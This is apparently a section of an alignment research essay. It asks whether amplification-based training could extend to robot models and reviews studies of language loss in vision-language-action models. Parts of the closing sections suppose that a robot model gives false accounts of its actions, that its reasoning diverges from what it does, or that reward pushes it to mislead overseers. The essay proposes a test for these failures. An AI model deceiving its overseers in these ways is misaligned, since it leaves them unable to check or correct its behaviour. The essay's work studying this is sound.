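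Hubinger replied that he mainly wanted the process to end in amplification, so he worried less about whether it would reach the ideal outcome of a debate. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly the same in the limit. Another commenter thought a weak M might never satisfy Amp(M), so the debate might not end. The post proposes a training method but reports no experiment.

Debate meets Hubinger's condition better than motor control does, because arguing well and answering questions well draw on many of the same abilities. But the post defines its questions and answers in natural language, so M would learn nothing about moving an arm from these debates. Tasks that amplification can already express in words seem to fit the condition better than the tasks that would extend amplification furthest.

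### Can one network learn language and movement?

Joint training of a robot model can work only if one network can handle both language and movement. Vision-language-action models, which usually start out as vision-language models, provide evidence on whether it can. The danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old skill as it learns a new one.

The usual remedy is *co-training*, which mixes ordinary vision-language examples with the robot data. RT-2, a Google robot model from 2023, learned both kinds of task in one network. It represented movements as special text tokens, so next-token training worked for both words and actions.

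Vision-language models tend to answer questions poorly after robot training. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether objects appear in a picture. Its score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. Mixing robot data and visual questions in equal parts did not prevent the decline.

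*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, with two robot models built from it, π0-FAST and π0.5, both from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. VQAv2 tests whether a model can answer questions about images, and ROUGE-L measures how closely its captions match those written by people. Robot success is the average over three sets of simulated tasks. The last four rows are attempts to combine PaliGemma with a robot model.

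| Model | VQAv2 | ROUGE-L | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 33.6 | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 1.2 | 80% |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 91% |
| Equal average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST | 21.7 | 8.3 | 0% |
| PaliGemma and π0.5, one setting per layer | 38.2 | 28.1 | 4% |
| PaliGemma and π0-FAST, separate settings within layers | 28.9 | 18.6 | 71% |
| PaliGemma and π0.5, separate settings within layers | 48.7 | 29.5 | 90% |

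π0.5 did badly on questions even though its developers had co-trained it on language. This does not show that co-training was useless, because the table has no version of π0.5 without it. Later training on robot data could also have erased what co-training had preserved. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that users who adapt such a model to their own task have to collect, store and train on vision-language data again to prevent forgetting, which makes adapting it much more expensive.

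Aissi and colleagues also tested PaliGemma and π0.5 with questions about scenes a robot might face. PaliGemma scored 44.4% on questions about the state of objects and 21.7% on questions about where things were. π0.5 scored 8.8% and 0%. Amplification requires M to answer the human's questions, and a robot model that can't answer where the glass is can't help anyone check how it handled the glass.

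### Recovering the lost language

Aissi and colleagues recovered much of the lost ability without retraining either model. For each layer, they calculated how robot training had changed the weights and split that change into many components. They then learned how much of each component to keep, on a scale from 0, which restored its value in PaliGemma, to 1, which kept the full change from robot training.

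Using a single number for each layer restored much of the language but almost none of the movement, apparently because the changes that damage language and those that produce movement are mixed together in the same layers. Movement also needed more components than language. Captions were about as good with the 16 largest components per layer as with more, while robot success stayed at 0% with 16, reached 64% with 256, and passed 90% only with 1,024.

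The objective they used resembles the worked example, because it includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

loss = λ₁ × text loss + λ₂ × KL(merged‖PaliGemma) + λ₃ × action loss + λ₄ × KL(merged‖robot model)

The λs are weights. Removing one term at a time from the version based on π0.5 gave these results:

| Objective | ROUGE-L | Robot success |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 29.5 | 93.3% |
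| Without the text loss | 21.9 | 95.6% |
| Without the penalty for leaving PaliGemma | 7.9 | 94.1% |
| Without the action loss | 34.6 | 0% |
| Without the penalty for leaving the robot model | 31.2 | 71.5% |

Penalizing divergence from PaliGemma preserved language better than training on captions did. This supports Hubinger's general idea that a model can gain one ability while a penalty keeps it close to a reference. But PaliGemma is fixed and already has good language skills, while Amp(M) changes throughout training and involves a person.

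The merged model also bears on the AlphaStar exchange. It is about the same size as the robot model, so a network that handles both movement and language does not have to be much larger. That helps answer the first of the commenter's two questions, but not the second, because Aissi and colleagues built their network from two finished models rather than finding it by joint training. They also tested only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, on simulated tasks from one main benchmark.

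### Protecting language during robot training

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to prevent the damage while the model was learning to move. Their robot model has a vision-language model as its backbone and a smaller network, called the action expert, that turns what the backbone has processed into smooth movements.

The action expert starts with random weights. In ordinary training, its early errors also change the backbone, which can damage what the backbone has already learned. *Knowledge insulation* blocks these changes. The action expert can use the backbone's output, but its errors adjust only its own weights.

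The backbone still has to learn about movement, so the researchers train it to predict actions in a coarser form, as tokens. It also learns from ordinary vision-language data, such as image captions, questions about pictures, and descriptions of what a robot should do next. The combined loss is

loss = −Σ log p(next token) + α × ‖(ω − a) − f‖²

The first term covers both words and action tokens. In the second term, a is a recorded movement, ω is random noise, and f is the action expert's prediction of the difference between them. The expert learns to turn noise into a movement by removing this difference. The weight α normally sets how much movement counts relative to language. With insulation, the two terms train separate sets of weights, so the researchers can set α to 1.

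This approach is similar to the version of π0.5 that Driess and colleagues describe, but that model first learned action tokens, and its developers added the action expert later. With knowledge insulation, the model learns action tokens and trains the action expert at the same time.

The researchers tested several versions on real robots. In one task, a robot had to put household items in a drawer in a place it had never seen:

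- Freezing the backbone, so that it could not forget anything, gave 0% success. Its original training had not taught it enough about robots.
- Without insulation, the model had trouble following instructions. π0, an earlier model that trained only on robot data, had similar trouble.
- π0-FAST followed instructions well but moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer.
- The insulated model did best overall.

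Vision-language data also helped. On a table-clearing task, a model without insulation could follow instructions well if it had trained on this data. The data was particularly important when a robot had to handle objects it had not seen in training. Developers may therefore be able to protect a model's language ability by insulating the backbone, mixing in other data, or both.

Insulation added about 20% to the computation per training step, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance on the table-clearing task. The gains on DROID, a public robot benchmark, were less clear. The insulated model scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, each ±0.09.

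Driess and colleagues' results look more encouraging than those in *TwinBrainVLA*, but the two studies measured different things. Driess and colleagues tested whether a robot did what someone asked, while *TwinBrainVLA* tested whether a model could still answer questions about pictures. A robot could follow "put the spoon in the drawer" without being able to explain whether it had done so safely. The studies also used different models and data mixtures. *Actions as Language* (2025) says that finding the right mixture is hard and may take many training runs and real-world tests.

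Even the insulated model sometimes ignored its instructions. Driess and colleagues think this happens because scenes in the training data often suggest what the robot should do, so the model learns to rely on the image. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* describes the same shortcut. An overseer may therefore think a robot is obeying an instruction that only matched what it would have done anyway.

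### From shared skills to oversight

The robot studies measure whether a model keeps its abilities, not whether it is honest or whether a person can use its answers to supervise its movements. A model could match PaliGemma on questions about pictures and still give a false account of why it tightened its grip. Similarly, a robot's written reasoning may not match its actions.

These robots also mostly learned by copying recorded movements, whereas the second objective in Hubinger's proposals is a reward for success. Copying does not reward a model for what a person does next, so it does not create the same incentive to mislead them. None of the studies included Amp(M), a catastrophe penalty or a final stage of annealing towards HCH.

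A direct test could start with a simulated arm and replace the human with a short program, like the one in the 2018 amplification experiments. The program would query M about the scene and use the answers to direct the arm. Researchers could compare imitation alone, reward alone, both together, and both together followed by annealing. They would need to measure how well the arm worked before and after annealing, and how often M answered falsely when doing so earned more reward. To test oversight, they could plant faults that the camera missed, such as excessive force on the glass, and count how many Amp(M) found.
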